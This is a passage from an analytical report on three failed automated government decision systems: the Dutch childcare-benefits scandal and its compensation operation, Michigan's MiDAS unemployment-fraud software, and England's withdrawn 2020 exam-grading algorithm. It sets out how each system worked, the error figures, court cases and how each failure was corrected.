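Toeslagen also had a warning from one of its own lawyers, Sandra Palmen, who is now the state secretary. In March 2017 she wrote a memo concluding that Toeslagen had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. Her superiors set the memo aside, and parliament did not learn of it until 2020.

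In August 2017 the National Ombudsman, after investigating the treatment of 232 families in the same case, publicly reached a similar conclusion, calling the approach disproportionately harsh and recommending compensation. The government paid none at the time, and the department could answer that the courts supported its position.

The data protection authority had stronger powers but poor information. It received a tip about nationality data in April 2017 and questioned the tax administration. In July the tax administration replied that it held no data on the dual nationality of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for checks. Nearly two years later, the director of Toeslagen acknowledged that this answer had been wrong or incomplete. The regulator's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, said the tax administration had put investigators on the wrong track several times, as Nextens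 reported in *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*.

### The court that agreed

The Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State was the final court of appeal for childcare benefit cases. For years its judges held that parents who could not show they had paid their full share of the costs had no right to any benefit for that year, and that Toeslagen had to reclaim the whole amount.

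These rulings harmed more parents than those who lost their cases. External review should have protected parents from the strict rule, but it entrenched the rule instead. The rulings confirmed to officials that the rule was the law, and gave lower courts and parents' lawyers little reason to expect another case to end differently.

On 23 October 2019 the judges reversed their position and held that parents who had paid part of the costs were entitled to a proportionate part of the benefit. They also held that Toeslagen could consider people's circumstances and reclaim less than the full amount. The ruling bound the department in every similar case. The strict practice, which thousands of objections had failed to change, ended at about the same time.

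In 2019 the judges found room for proportionality without parliament amending the law first. This weakens the best defence of the earlier rulings, which is that judges must apply the law even when they dislike the results, and that parliament could have changed it. A parliamentary committee concluded in its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), that the law had never required such harshness and that the administrative courts had helped to sustain it for years. In 2021 the Council of State's judges acknowledged that they had kept to the strict interpretation for too long.

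The start of the correction lag is hard to date. Government auditors later studied a group of recognised victims whose cases concerned benefit years from 2007 to 2019, which suggests a lag of about 12 years. More than two of those years came after the Ombudsman's report.

### Two inquiries and two fines

The 2020 committee found that the parents' treatment had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax administration. The government resigned on 15 January 2021.

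Parliament then set up a committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service to examine more broadly how the state fights fraud. Its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), found that all three branches of government had been blind to the injustice. Ministers and parliament had made laws under which a small mistake counted as fraud. Officials had used the expected proceeds of fraud control to justify its budget, which gave them a reason to find more fraud than there was. The administrative courts had known about the devastating results and ignored them. The committee recommended abolishing the benefits system and moving the Council of State's judges into the ordinary judiciary. It also warned that the underlying patterns were still in place.

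Even that inquiry worked from an incomplete record. In April 2026 the government told parliament that a "data vault" had resurfaced, containing files that officials should have given to the committee (Ministerie van Financiën, *Datakluis*, 2026).

The data protection authority imposed a fine of €2.75 million in December 2021 for the misuse of nationality data. Computable reported that the tax administration should have erased its records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities in January 2014. In April 2022 the authority imposed a second fine, of €3.7 million, for the blacklist. Both fines moved money from one part of the state to another, so any deterrent effect must have come mainly from the publicity.

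### Undoing the damage

It took a court ruling to stop the strict rule, and repairing its effects has already taken more than six years. When the government decided in 2020 to compensate the victims, it expected several thousand. More than 68,000 people have come forward and 44,000 have received compensation, usually starting at €30,000, according to NL Times (*Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026).

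The operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, and the government expects the total to stay within €11.6 billion. A total of €11.6 billion would be about €264,000 for each compensated parent, more than 26 times the average yearly benefit in the model's childcare cases. Some of this money goes to creditors, children and former partners or funds a large organisation, but a refund would still have been far cheaper. By the time repair began, many families had lost jobs, homes or marriages, and cancelling a debt cannot reverse those losses.

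Officials had finished nearly all the full assessments of parents by early 2026, according to *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026* (2026). The remaining work is mostly on claims for "additional damage", meaning losses beyond the standard payment. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), from July, reports more than 20,000 such claims and an expected total of about 26,000. A committee had been assessing them one by one, which at that pace would have taken at least another 10 to 20 years.

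The government therefore moved parents to two faster routes. Parents can tell their story to a foundation called SGH, which works out their compensation, or enter their losses on a government website called MijnHerstel. The website can produce an offer within a month, and the foundation takes about three times as long. Four in five parents nevertheless choose the foundation, Dagblad010 reports in *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026), probably because they would rather talk to someone outside the tax administration that ruined them over a form.

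This has created another backlog, with about 7,250 claims open at the foundation in July. By September it was settling around 300 a month. At that rate it would need until mid-2028 to clear them, even if nobody else joined. The government wants to compensate all parents by the end of 2027. Palmen says the foundation must settle at least 675 claims a month to meet that deadline, and she has appointed a taskforce to speed up the process.

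A Dutch authority that misses a deadline can owe the applicant a penalty, but in June 2026 the Council of State concluded that these penalties no longer worked as an incentive in the recovery operation. The ministry conceded that its compensation system could not handle the numbers and had not complied with the law.

The number of people with a claim may also grow. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague published a ruling that the state is liable for harm to the children of one victim. On 3 December three members of parliament put questions to the government about the ruling (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

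### Who was a victim?

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 compensated parents had not been victims. Its sources were seven people closely involved and internal emails and memos. At a minimum of €30,000 each, payments to these parents would total at least €600 million.

The dispute arose from how the recovery organisation handled missing letters. If Toeslagen had stopped a benefit without first giving the parent a chance to respond, the organisation could treat that as bias and recognise the parent as a victim. Officials believed that the old records of letters were incomplete, so they accepted a parent's statement that no letter had come. Some of them warned that it was implausible for so many letters to have gone missing, but their superiors kept the policy.

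In the summer of 2024 the organisation received a concrete tip that the records existed. Palmen asked the government's internal auditors, Auditdienst Rijk, to examine them. In a Ministerie van Financiën letter of 6 February 2026, she told parliament that the information was accurate and complete. By then, officials had finished nearly all the assessments it would have helped with.

Palmen rejects NRC's figure. She argues that a missing letter was never a separate ground for compensation, only one circumstance that could point to bias. A parent who received every letter might still have a claim because the department demanded too many documents, applied the intent label wrongly or reclaimed a whole year's benefit over something trivial. This is a strong objection, and it means that matching names to letters is not enough to count the undeserving cases.

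Her other argument is that the records show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how people responded. This is weaker, because the same set of answers describes records of replies received and gives the 87% response rate. The records are imperfect, since some parents handed in papers at a counter and staff did not always register them properly. But they are evidence, and the ministry itself uses them when parents object, appeal or sue.

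The figure of 20,000 has therefore been neither confirmed nor refuted, and probably never will be. The recovery organisation did not record why it recognised each parent for each year. It can say that about 34,000 parents qualified at least once because of institutional bias, but not how many of those cases depended on a missing letter. Only a complete reassessment, including new interviews, could determine that number.

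Palmen has ruled out reopening the cases of parents the government has already recognised. The government promised at the start not to do this, and she thinks it would be unworkable and cause great distress. In 2020, believing the parents was a reasonable choice for a state that had wrongly disbelieved so many of them and thought its own records were unreliable. That choice became harder to defend once officials had good reason to think the records existed, but by then the state had made its promise to parents who had good reason to distrust it.

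## MiDAS: fraud findings without human review in Michigan

Dutch officials sometimes treated parents as deliberate wrongdoers because their debts were large. In Michigan, software issued findings of intentional fraud against unemployed people, most often because they had not answered a questionnaire.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency was short of money when it planned MiDAS. It owed the federal government US$3.8 billion after the 2008 recession, as Carr reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. Auditors also told the agency that its staff were too hesitant to accuse claimants of fraud, which might have cost it $158 million to $278 million over three years, according to the news site Bridge Michigan. The consulting firm CSG Government Solutions advised the agency to reverse this culture.

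CSG also advised that the software should only recommend decisions and that an examiner should review each one. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC* records both pieces of advice. The agency did not have examiners review most fraud cases. CSG bears some responsibility, since it had helped write a tender asking for software that could decide cases without staff.

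The software company FAST Enterprises built the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to the agency's rules. MiDAS began handling fraud cases on 1 October 2013. A new state budget cut more than 500 agency jobs that year.

### From mismatch to seizure

A case usually began with a mismatch between records. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency asked them to break the total down by week. When they didn't, the software spread the total evenly across the 13 weeks, much as Robodebt averaged annual pay. Anyone who had drawn benefits during the quarter then appeared to have hidden earnings, as the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explains in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020). A former employer could also trigger a case by claiming that someone had quit.

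MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire, which first asked whether they had intentionally given false information to get benefits. It then asked why they believed they were entitled to benefits and offered eight answers. Three of these led to a finding of fraud even if the claimant had denied any intent to deceive: "I needed the money", that someone else had reported for them, and that someone else had filed their claim. Almost everyone claims unemployment benefits because they need money, so the first of these answers is not evidence that a claimant lied.

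People had 10 days to reply online or 14 days by post. If they missed the deadline, the decision rules treated them as having knowingly deceived the agency. The US Department of Labor, which oversees state unemployment schemes, later found that most of the fraud findings it examined resulted from missed deadlines.

Michigan law defined fraud as an intentional misrepresentation, but the software could not assess intent. Staff could do most of the steps by hand, but they applied the same decision rules as the software. In one woman's case, according to the log, the software moved findings from "pending" to closed within seconds, sometime between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

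The agency then issued two notices with the same title and form number. One explained the alleged overpayment, while the other announced that the person had intentionally misled the agency, without giving a reason for thinking so. A separate list of overpayments added interest of 1% a month and a penalty. For a first finding under $500, the penalty was twice the overpayment, and for anything larger it was four times. Patti Jo Cahoo, later the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit over MiDAS, had an alleged overpayment of $7,095, so before interest the agency demanded:

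$7,095 + (4 × $7,095) = $35,475

Anyone who did not appeal within 30 days got a demand for the full amount. If they didn't pay, the agency took their tax refunds and, if that wasn't enough, part of their wages.

### Accusations about old claims

MiDAS searched claims from the previous six years, so it accused people who had stopped claiming long before. The agency posted questionnaires to the benefits accounts of anyone who had chosen paperless contact, but former claimants had little reason to log in. The email telling them to check the account did not mention fraud or eligibility. The agency mailed letters to others at their last known address, and the system kept using that address even after letters came back as undeliverable.

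Teddy Broe collected unemployment benefits from April to August 2013. The agency posted two findings against him to his online account in July 2014 and demanded $8,302, according to the Michigan Supreme Court in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2019). He no longer used the account and did not appeal until April 2015. The agency rejected his appeal as late and seized his tax refunds the next month. Its notices did not mention that people could appeal late if they had a good reason. In November 2015 it withdrew both findings.

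Replying to the agency on time did not always prevent a fraud finding. Grant Bauserman and his former employer both told the agency that he had not worked there while claiming unemployment benefits, and the employer later explained that it had paid him once in 2014 for work he did in 2013. The agency found fraud anyway and demanded $19,910. He appealed the next day, but only against the fraud notice and not against the similar-looking notice about the overpayment. In June 2015, before anyone had resolved his appeal, the agency took his tax refunds.

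Some claimants neglected messages from the agency. Someone checked Cahoo's online account 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding, and she admitted that she regularly deleted the agency's emails. Better notices would therefore have prevented only some of the false findings. Ignoring a questionnaire does not show that a person lied on an earlier claim.

### What the error figures count

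Accounts of MiDAS give error figures that seem to conflict, mostly because they count different things. Michigan Public's *State review* reported that the system had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud, and that a state review of some of them had found 93% wrong. The case summary in Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) says 22,000 cases were reviewed. It attributes the review to the state auditor, but the agency's statements indicate that the agency did it. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) probably got its number by taking 93% of 22,000, which is about 20,500. If so, the 20,000 "people" are cases, from a review that had not finished.

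The auditor's own figure, from February 2016, is that judges had upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed. Open Minds and the Michigan AFL-CIO, a union federation, both presented this as a 92% error rate for the system, the latter in *Auditor General Hits Snyder on Screw-Ups in UI "Robofraud" & Veterans Home*. But as with Britain's disability benefit, appeal results can't show how often the original decisions were wrong. The mistake is easy to miss because 92% is so close to 93%.

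The 40,000 figure comes from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), which estimated that about that many people were involved in roughly 50,000 fraud cases. Some of them had committed fraud, but Michigan Public's *State says it will pay $20 million to people wrongly accused* described about 40,000 people as wrongly accused.

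The best figures come from the agency's finished review, announced in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Of 67,739 cases, involving 49,910 people, appeals had resolved 4,955 and the agency had reviewed the other 62,784. The district court in Cahoo mentions 67,740 "individuals", but this is almost certainly a count of cases, since it is one more than the agency's case total.

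| How the agency first decided | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By computer | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |
| All | 62,784 | 70% | about 44,100 |

The agency therefore reversed about 460 findings for every week the system ran. One person could have several cases, so the number of wrongly accused people must be lower than 44,100 unless successful appeals make up the difference.

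A person could still owe money after a fraud finding was reversed. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud. That is plausible for people who misunderstood a reporting rule, but less so where the only evidence of an overpayment was a quarter's wages averaged over its 13 weeks.

### Whether human involvement helped

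Reviewers reversed 44% of the findings in which an investigator had been involved and 85% of those made by computer. The first rate is about half the second, but this difference probably overstates how much human involvement reduced errors. Reviewers overturned every finding that rested on a failure to reply, and the computer had made many of those. The agency also did not assign cases to investigators at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

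A 44% error rate is still terrible, and the agency's interim figures help to explain it. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 cases in which staff had some involvement and reversed 6,872 of them, or 47.5%. In 72% of these reversals, the original finding had relied on averaged wages, which the Department of Labor had since disallowed. Averaging therefore accounts for about 34 of the 47.5 percentage points. An investigator who accepted the averaged wages would reach the same wrong answer as the software.

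It is also unclear how much work the investigators did. The agency once estimated that about 14.8% of the findings potentially came from automatic decisions, but its final review put 64% of the cases in the computer group. In court, the contractors argued that human examiners had decided at least four of the five plaintiffs' cases. The judge replied that the decision rules had dictated the result regardless of who applied them.

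Some evidence suggests that the agency's decisions improved after August 2015, when it stopped issuing automatic fraud findings and told trained staff to contact claimants or employers where necessary. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the auditor had found that judges sided with the agency in only 21% of appeals that did not involve fraud. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or changed 41% of the agency's decisions in all types of appeal. The two figures cover different mixes of cases, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from human review.

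### Penalties as revenue

Penalties and interest went into a state fund, which grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. The legislature took $10 million of it to help balance the state budget. A $1,000 overpayment was worth $1,000 to the state if it was an honest mistake and $5,000 if it was fraud. In its first quarter using MiDAS, the agency recovered $63 million in overpayments, about double the $31 million it recovered the quarter before.

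Michigan had toughened its fraud penalties in 2011, so MiDAS was not responsible for all of the fund's growth. The growth also doesn't prove that anyone designed the decision rules to raise money, but it gave the state a reason not to examine MiDAS too closely. Reported revenue would have risen whether the agency caught more fraud or accused more innocent people, and earlier audits had criticised the agency only for finding too little fraud.

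### The warnings and the shutdown

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former director of the agency, testified that he had advised against the decision rules for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". In its *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan could not establish which director he had told. Sharon Moffet-Massey, who became director in April 2014, had the authority to approve any change to MiDAS but testified that she was unaware of problems with it.

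Meanwhile, claimants appealed about 7% of the fraud cases, a far higher share than the one in 2,000 Robodebt debts that reached external review. But the queue of all benefit appeals, which had been growing since before the launch, passed 26,000 in April 2015. As in Australia, a successful appeal cleared one person but did not change the decision rules.

That same month, claimants filed a federal class action, *Zynda v. Arwood*, arguing that the fraud findings were unconstitutional. By July, the state auditor had also criticised how the agency handled returned mail. Moffet-Massey had the automatic fraud findings switched off around August 2015 because, she said, staff had told her the system was finding fraud too often. That may be true, but the lawsuit and the audit gave her other reasons to act, and she still defended the method afterwards. In September she told the Department of Labor that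 its rules set no real limit on automatic decisions. The department disagreed, and in November it formally found that the agency had broken federal law.

The correction lag was about 22 months, less than half that of Robodebt, but repair took much longer. The agency began reviewing old cases in 2016 and settled the *Zynda* suit in February 2017. It agreed to review the remaining findings, stop collecting on them in the meantime, and give people notice of an accusation and time to respond, as Hector reports in *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims*. Michigan also passed a law against fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. By August 2017 the agency was refunding $20.8 million.

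Even the agency's corrections depended on its old address records. In October 2016 it mailed one woman a new decision on her case, and the letter came back as undeliverable.

### A deadline that excluded the earliest victims

Refunds did not compensate people for evictions or bankruptcies. Bauserman sued the agency in a state court on 9 September 2015, and Broe and a third man, Karl Williams, joined him. Michigan law gave them six months to bring such a claim, and the dispute over when that period began lasted until 2019.

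An appeals court ruled that the filing period began when the agency sent its notices, which would have ended the case for all three men. The Michigan Supreme Court held that it began when the state first took a person's money, since that person had lost no property before then. Bauserman and Broe could therefore continue their claims, because they lost their tax refunds in mid-2015. Williams had filed too late, because the agency had been taking money from his wages since May 2014 at the latest.

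The same rule excluded the earliest people affected, those whose first loss came before 9 March 2015, six months before Bauserman filed. To meet the deadline, they would have had to start their own claims against the state before that suit existed. Many could still get refunds, but none shared in the later compensation.

The state then argued that it did not owe damages at all. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people can sue the state for money when it violates their rights under the Michigan constitution, unless another adequate remedy exists. Two dissenters thought only the legislature could create such a right. The third would have kept an existing test, under which she thought no damages were due. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement three months later.

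People qualified for the settlement if the agency had first accused them through its automatic process and had first taken their money on or after 9 March 2015. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports that 8,205 people qualified, about one in six of all those with a fraud finding, but only 3,206 of them claimed. The lawyers mailed notices in February 2023, and people had to send in a registration form by 5 April and a claim form by 14 April, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Bauserman Unemployment Insurance Agency False Fraud Class Action Deadline Nears* (2023). As with Robodebt, compensation went to people who could manage the paperwork, even though the scandal had involved people who had not returned a form.

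After legal fees and other costs, about $13.2 million remained, or roughly $4,100 per claimant. The total included extra awards to 969 people for hardships such as evictions and bankruptcies. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the automatic findings stopped.

### Suing the contractors and officials

Cahoo and four other claimants instead sued the companies behind MiDAS and individual officials in federal court, arguing that they had lost money without a fair process. In December 2020 Judge David Lawson found strong evidence that the system's built-in procedures had failed to meet even basic constitutional standards, but he would not let the five sue on behalf of other claimants.

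His reason was that MiDAS had failed people in different ways. Some got a confusing notice, some got none, and only some cases involved averaged wages. He thought people the agency had found guilty solely for not replying might have made a suitable group, but the plaintiffs in that position had complications from their own bankruptcies. In Australia, the debts rested on a single unlawful calculation, so one test case could invalidate the method. A system with several separate faults can be harder to challenge as a whole, even though it is worse.

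In 2021 Lawson allowed the claims against FAST, CSG and two officials to continue. FAST argued that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith. Lawson rejected this argument because Michigan law already required the agency's representatives to examine claims and determine the facts.

The officials, Moffet-Massey and Geskey, won on appeal in 2023. American officials are immune from such suits unless they violate a right that earlier cases have clearly established. The appeals court's decision, published in FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, noted that the remaining plaintiffs had already stopped receiving benefits when the agency accused them. They had been sent notices and had a chance to appeal months or years before they lost any money, and no earlier case clearly made that unconstitutional. The long delay that made the accusations so easy to miss thus helped the officials'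 defence. The claims against FAST and CSG were still open then. MIRS reported in January 2024 that a separate federal lawsuit had recently been settled. It did not name the case, but it was probably referring to *Cahoo*.

### MiDAS after 2015

The agency switched off only the automatic fraud findings and kept using the rest of MiDAS. In the spring of 2020, when the pandemic put huge numbers of people out of work, the system flagged 540,000 of 1.7 million claims for possible fraud, which froze payments for weeks or months. Criminals were making false claims on a large scale, so the agency had good reason to check identities. But Steve Gray, who had helped expose the earlier false findings and was by then the agency's director, said preventing overpayments seemed to take priority in MiDAS over paying people who qualified.

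The agency also collected on old cases. Felicia Christian was falsely accused of fraud in 2015, and judges cleared her in a series of appeals in 2018 and 2019. When she lost her job in 2020, the agency began taking nearly $300 from her benefits every two weeks to recover the disputed debt.

The agency has hired the consulting firm Deloitte to build a replacement. Bridge Michigan put the cost at $78 million. In January 2024 the agency expected the new system to be fully working in 2025, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

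Michigan has since agreed to pay $55 million to settle another class action, while denying wrongdoing. According to OpenClassActions' *$55M Michigan Unemployment Insurance Class Action Settlement*, the allegations cover benefit claims that people filed between March 2020 and April 2024. The plaintiffs allege, among other things, that the state's unemployment agency collected money from people while their appeals were pending, as it had done to Bauserman in 2015.

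## England's 2020 exam grades: an algorithm withdrawn in four days

It took between 22 months and about 12 years to stop the three welfare systems. We can't learn what makes correction fast from slow cases alone, because a failure corrected within a week might share many of their features. England's 2020 exam results are a fast case to compare them with. On 13 August pupils received A-level grades that a statistical model had largely determined, and on 17 August the government abandoned those grades.

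Most pupils who take A levels do so at 18. Grades run from A* to E, with U for a fail, and universities usually make offers conditional on particular grades. In March 2020 the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. He directed Ofqual, the exam regulator, to have grades calculated instead and to keep national results similar to earlier years.

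Ofqual officials told MPs on 2 September that their first choice had been to hold socially distanced exams, their second to delay the exams, and their third to use calculated grades (Education Committee, *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children’s services*, 2020). They had warned ministers on 16 March that adjusting teachers' estimates fairly for every pupil would be "challenging, if not impossible".

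### How the model set a grade

Teachers submitted the grade they thought each pupil would most likely have got, and ranked the pupils in each subject. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), using the teachers' grades would have raised the share of A-level grades at A or above from 25.2% in 2019 to 37.7%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Some schools also graded more generously than others, so a pupil's grade would have depended partly on their school.

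In larger classes, which accounted for most A-level grades, Ofqual therefore used the teachers' ranking but not their grades. The model started from the school's results in the subject over the previous three years. It then adjusted them if this year's pupils had done better or worse than earlier ones at GCSE, the exams that pupils take at 16. For each grade, it predicted the share of the class that would reach that grade or higher:

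predicted share = school's past share + r × (national prediction for this year's pupils − national prediction for past pupils)

The national predictions were the shares of pupils who would reach the grade if they did as well as others with similar GCSE results. The weight r was the proportion of pupils whose GCSE results Ofqual could match, either this year or in the past, whichever was lower. Exam boards then gave out the predicted grades in rank order. A final national adjustment could change the grades of pupils close to a grade boundary.

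Suppose 60 pupils at a school took A-level biology over the past three years. None got an A* or an A, and three failed. This year's class has 20 pupils, and Ofqual has GCSE results for all of them. Nineteen are in the fifth of ten national bands for GCSE results, as were all the earlier pupils. The other pupil is in the top band, and her teachers rank her first and expect her to get an A*.

In the figures Ofqual used to illustrate its method, 36.1% of top-band pupils got an A*, compared with 0.5% in the fifth band. Her presence therefore raises the predicted share of A*s in the class by:

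(36.1% − 0.5%) ÷ 20 = 1.78 percentage points

The school's past share of A*s was zero, so the model predicts that 1.78% of 20 pupils, or 0.36 of a pupil, will get one, which rounds to zero. The same calculation for A or above gives 0.72 of a pupil, which rounds to one, so she gets an A. If one in 20 of the school's past pupils had got an A*, she would have got one too. The lowest-ranked pupil fails because one in 20 of the school's past pupils failed, even if the teachers expected everyone to pass.

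Past results are a poor guide when a class is very small, so Ofqual made an exception. It combined this year's class size with the total number of past pupils in a type of average called the harmonic mean:

average = 2 ÷ (1 ÷ this year's pupils + 1 ÷ past pupils)

If the average was below 5, the teachers' grades stood. If it was above 15, the model's grades replaced them, and in between the model blended the two. A class that had three pupils every year would have an average of 4.5 and keep its teachers' grades, so the girl would have kept her A* in a class that size. A class that had ten pupils every year would have an average of 15 and get the model's grades. On 2019 figures, more than half of A-level classes had an average of 15 or less, but they held only about a fifth of the entries.

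This exception helped private schools, which often have small classes. The share of their grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points from 2019, compared with 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges. Ofqual's chair, Taylor, admitted in *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee* that the regulator had known about the problem and found no solution. He added that the model still reduced private schools' relative advantage overall, because teachers' unadjusted grades would have favoured them more.

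### What the accuracy figures missed

The model lowered 39.1% of A-level grades, about 281,000, and raised 2.2%. About nine in ten reductions were by a single grade.

A lowered grade could still be correct. Taylor gave MPs the example of 1,000 pupils who each have an 80% chance of an A. A teacher could reasonably predict an A for all of them, but in a normal year about 200 would miss it in the exam. The model had to pick those 200 without an exam, and nobody could check afterwards whether it had picked correctly. In Robodebt, by contrast, payslips could show what a person had really earned.

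Ofqual compared 11 approaches using data from 2019, when pupils had sat real exams. Excluding schools with fewer than ten pupils in the subject, the approach it chose came within one grade of the real result for more than 90% of pupils in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. This was a poor test of whether pupils would accept their grades. It counted a B as accurate for someone who would have got an A, although an applicant can lose a university place over one grade. The accuracy estimates also assumed that schools had ranked their pupils correctly.

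Ofqual replied that ordinary exam marking is about as inconsistent. The comparison is reasonable, but pupils in 2020 had no exam paper to be reviewed. A pupil who sits an exam can affect the result and then ask for a review of the marking. A-level marking drew about 60,000 such challenges in 2019.

### From Thursday to Monday

Ofqual knew that the model would treat some strong pupils at weak schools unfairly. It estimated that this affected about 0.2% of grades and relied on appeals to correct them. A school could appeal on behalf of such a pupil, but pupils themselves could appeal only over bias or discrimination.

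Shortly before the English results, Scotland abandoned the grades from a similar model after a public outcry. Williamson responded by promising English pupils a new kind of appeal, based on their mock exams. Ofqual had advised him that it could not be confident of making this work. When the results came out on Thursday 13 August, nobody had settled the rules for these appeals.

Ofqual also waited until that day to publish the full details of the model. It had told schools it would do so in its *letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020), and Taylor later explained that publishing earlier would have let some pupils work out their grades. This was a good reason for secrecy, but the secrecy prevented outsiders from checking the final model before it affected anyone. The Office for Statistics Regulation (2020), which oversees official statistics, had said the day before the results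 that regulating such models was outside its role. On Friday the Royal Statistical Society (2020) formally asked the office to review them.

Ofqual agreed rules for the mock-exam appeals with Williamson's office and published them at about 3 p.m. on Saturday. Few pupils had sat a full set of mocks under exam conditions. Head teachers had also signed a declaration that the teachers' grades were the most likely results, so a school that used a mock to claim a grade higher than the teachers' would contradict itself. The rules therefore kept appeals consistent with the teachers' grades.

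That evening Williamson phoned the chief regulator and then Taylor to say that the rules did not match government policy. Ofqual's board met at about 10 p.m., and Ofqual took the rules off its website. By then the board could see that mock-exam appeals would probably leave 85% to 90% of pupils with their teachers' grades anyway. The appeals would take time that applicants didn't have and would exclude pupils with no suitable mock result.

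After more talks on Sunday, Ofqual decided to use the teachers' grades for everyone, and the government announced the change on Monday 17 August. Pupils kept the model's grade if it was higher (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020). The decision also covered GCSEs, whose results were due later that week, so no pupil received a GCSE grade that the model had lowered.

For A levels, the four days were mostly a delay in repair. The model had finished producing the grades before any pupil saw one, so there were no new decisions to halt. Repairs in the welfare cases took years, which makes the contrast with them even sharper.

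### Why it was so fast

Early warnings do not explain why the algorithm was withdrawn so quickly. After the March warning, a paper for ministers on 1 May described the risk of widespread dissatisfaction, and on 7 August officials briefed the prime minister's office on the danger to unusually strong pupils. The withdrawal came five months after the first warning. As with Robodebt, the warnings came before the system affected anyone.

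England's case differed from Robodebt once the results were out, because all pupils received them on the same morning. Robodebt's letters went out over more than four years, so a recipient could easily believe that theirs was an isolated mistake. In England, applicants could also lose their university places if a correction was delayed by even a few weeks, which made it hard for officials to wait for individual appeals.

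Schools could also compare the results with the grades they had submitted. One MP described a college where the model had marked down more than 70% of the students. The comparison made the reductions obvious, but it was fairly weak evidence of error because the teachers had been optimistic. Robodebt recipients with payslips had much better evidence and waited years, so being able to spot a discrepancy is clearly not enough to get it corrected quickly.

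Pupils also had more political support, because their parents, teachers and MPs could all complain at once and nobody had accused the pupils of cheating the state. Taylor wrote that the approach failed to win public confidence even though it was "operating exactly as we had intended". He thinks a better algorithm would not have made the results much more acceptable. Scotland's experience partly supports this view, since its model put more weight on teachers' grades and the public rejected it too.

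Public pressure could work quickly because a fallback was ready. Schools had sent in teachers' grades in June, so for A levels and GCSEs the exam boards only had to replace one set of grades with another. Not all private candidates, who study outside a school, had this fallback. About 3,300 got an A-level grade, but others had no teacher who could provide one. The government could not give them replacement grades in August, and their main option was to sit exams in the autumn.

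Students taking vocational BTECs also waited longer. Pearson, which awards BTECs, decided to revise its grades after the A-level reversal and withdrew its results at 5 p.m. the day before GCSE results came out. Most students got their revised grades more than a week later. Ofqual said the recalculation was harder because schools still held some of the information. The committee's chair, Robert Halfon, thought officials had treated up to 450,000 BTEC students as an afterthought. Both explanations are plausible, so we can't tell from the BTEC delay whether political attention or a ready fallback mattered more.

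Comparing England with the other UK nations doesn't show whether the shared results day or the availability of teachers' grades made the reversal so fast. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland all withdrew similar models, but their pupils also received results together and had teachers' grades available. Scotland's reversal also put pressure on the other three, so the four cases are not independent. The most likely explanation is that public anger and the university deadline forced ministers to act, and the teachers' grades let them do it within four days. Without those grades, the same anger would probably have led to months of appeals or late exams.

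### The cost of using teachers' grades

The fallback was quick, but it inflated grades. At least 37.7% of A-level grades were A or above, compared with 27.6% under the model. The share of A*s rose from 7.7% in 2019 to at least 13.9%.

Universities make more offers than they have places because they expect some applicants to miss their grades. After the reversal, many more applicants met their conditions, but universities had already begun filling places, so some courses had more qualified applicants than they could take. Taylor told MPs that more students might drop out or need extra help, and that many were deferring their places, which would affect the following year's applicants.

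The reversal also brought back the unfairness between schools that the model was supposed to remove. Some schools had checked their grades against past results, as Ofqual's guidance suggested, and submitted lower grades than more optimistic schools did. They could correct mistakes, but having been cautious was not a reason to raise a grade. Pupils could not appeal on the sole ground that they disagreed with their teacher's judgement. David Simmonds, one of the MPs on the committee, said he was getting many more complaints about the reversal than about the original A-level results.

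The model's effect on disadvantaged pupils depended on the grade. Halfon cited education department figures showing that it cut the share of grades at C or above by 10.4 percentage points for pupils from poorer backgrounds and 8.3 for those from richer ones, so returning to teachers' grades helped poorer pupils more at that level. But Taylor, who was defending his own organisation, said that pupils with As and A*s in disadvantaged areas had done relatively better under the model. The two claims are compatible because they concern different grade ranges.

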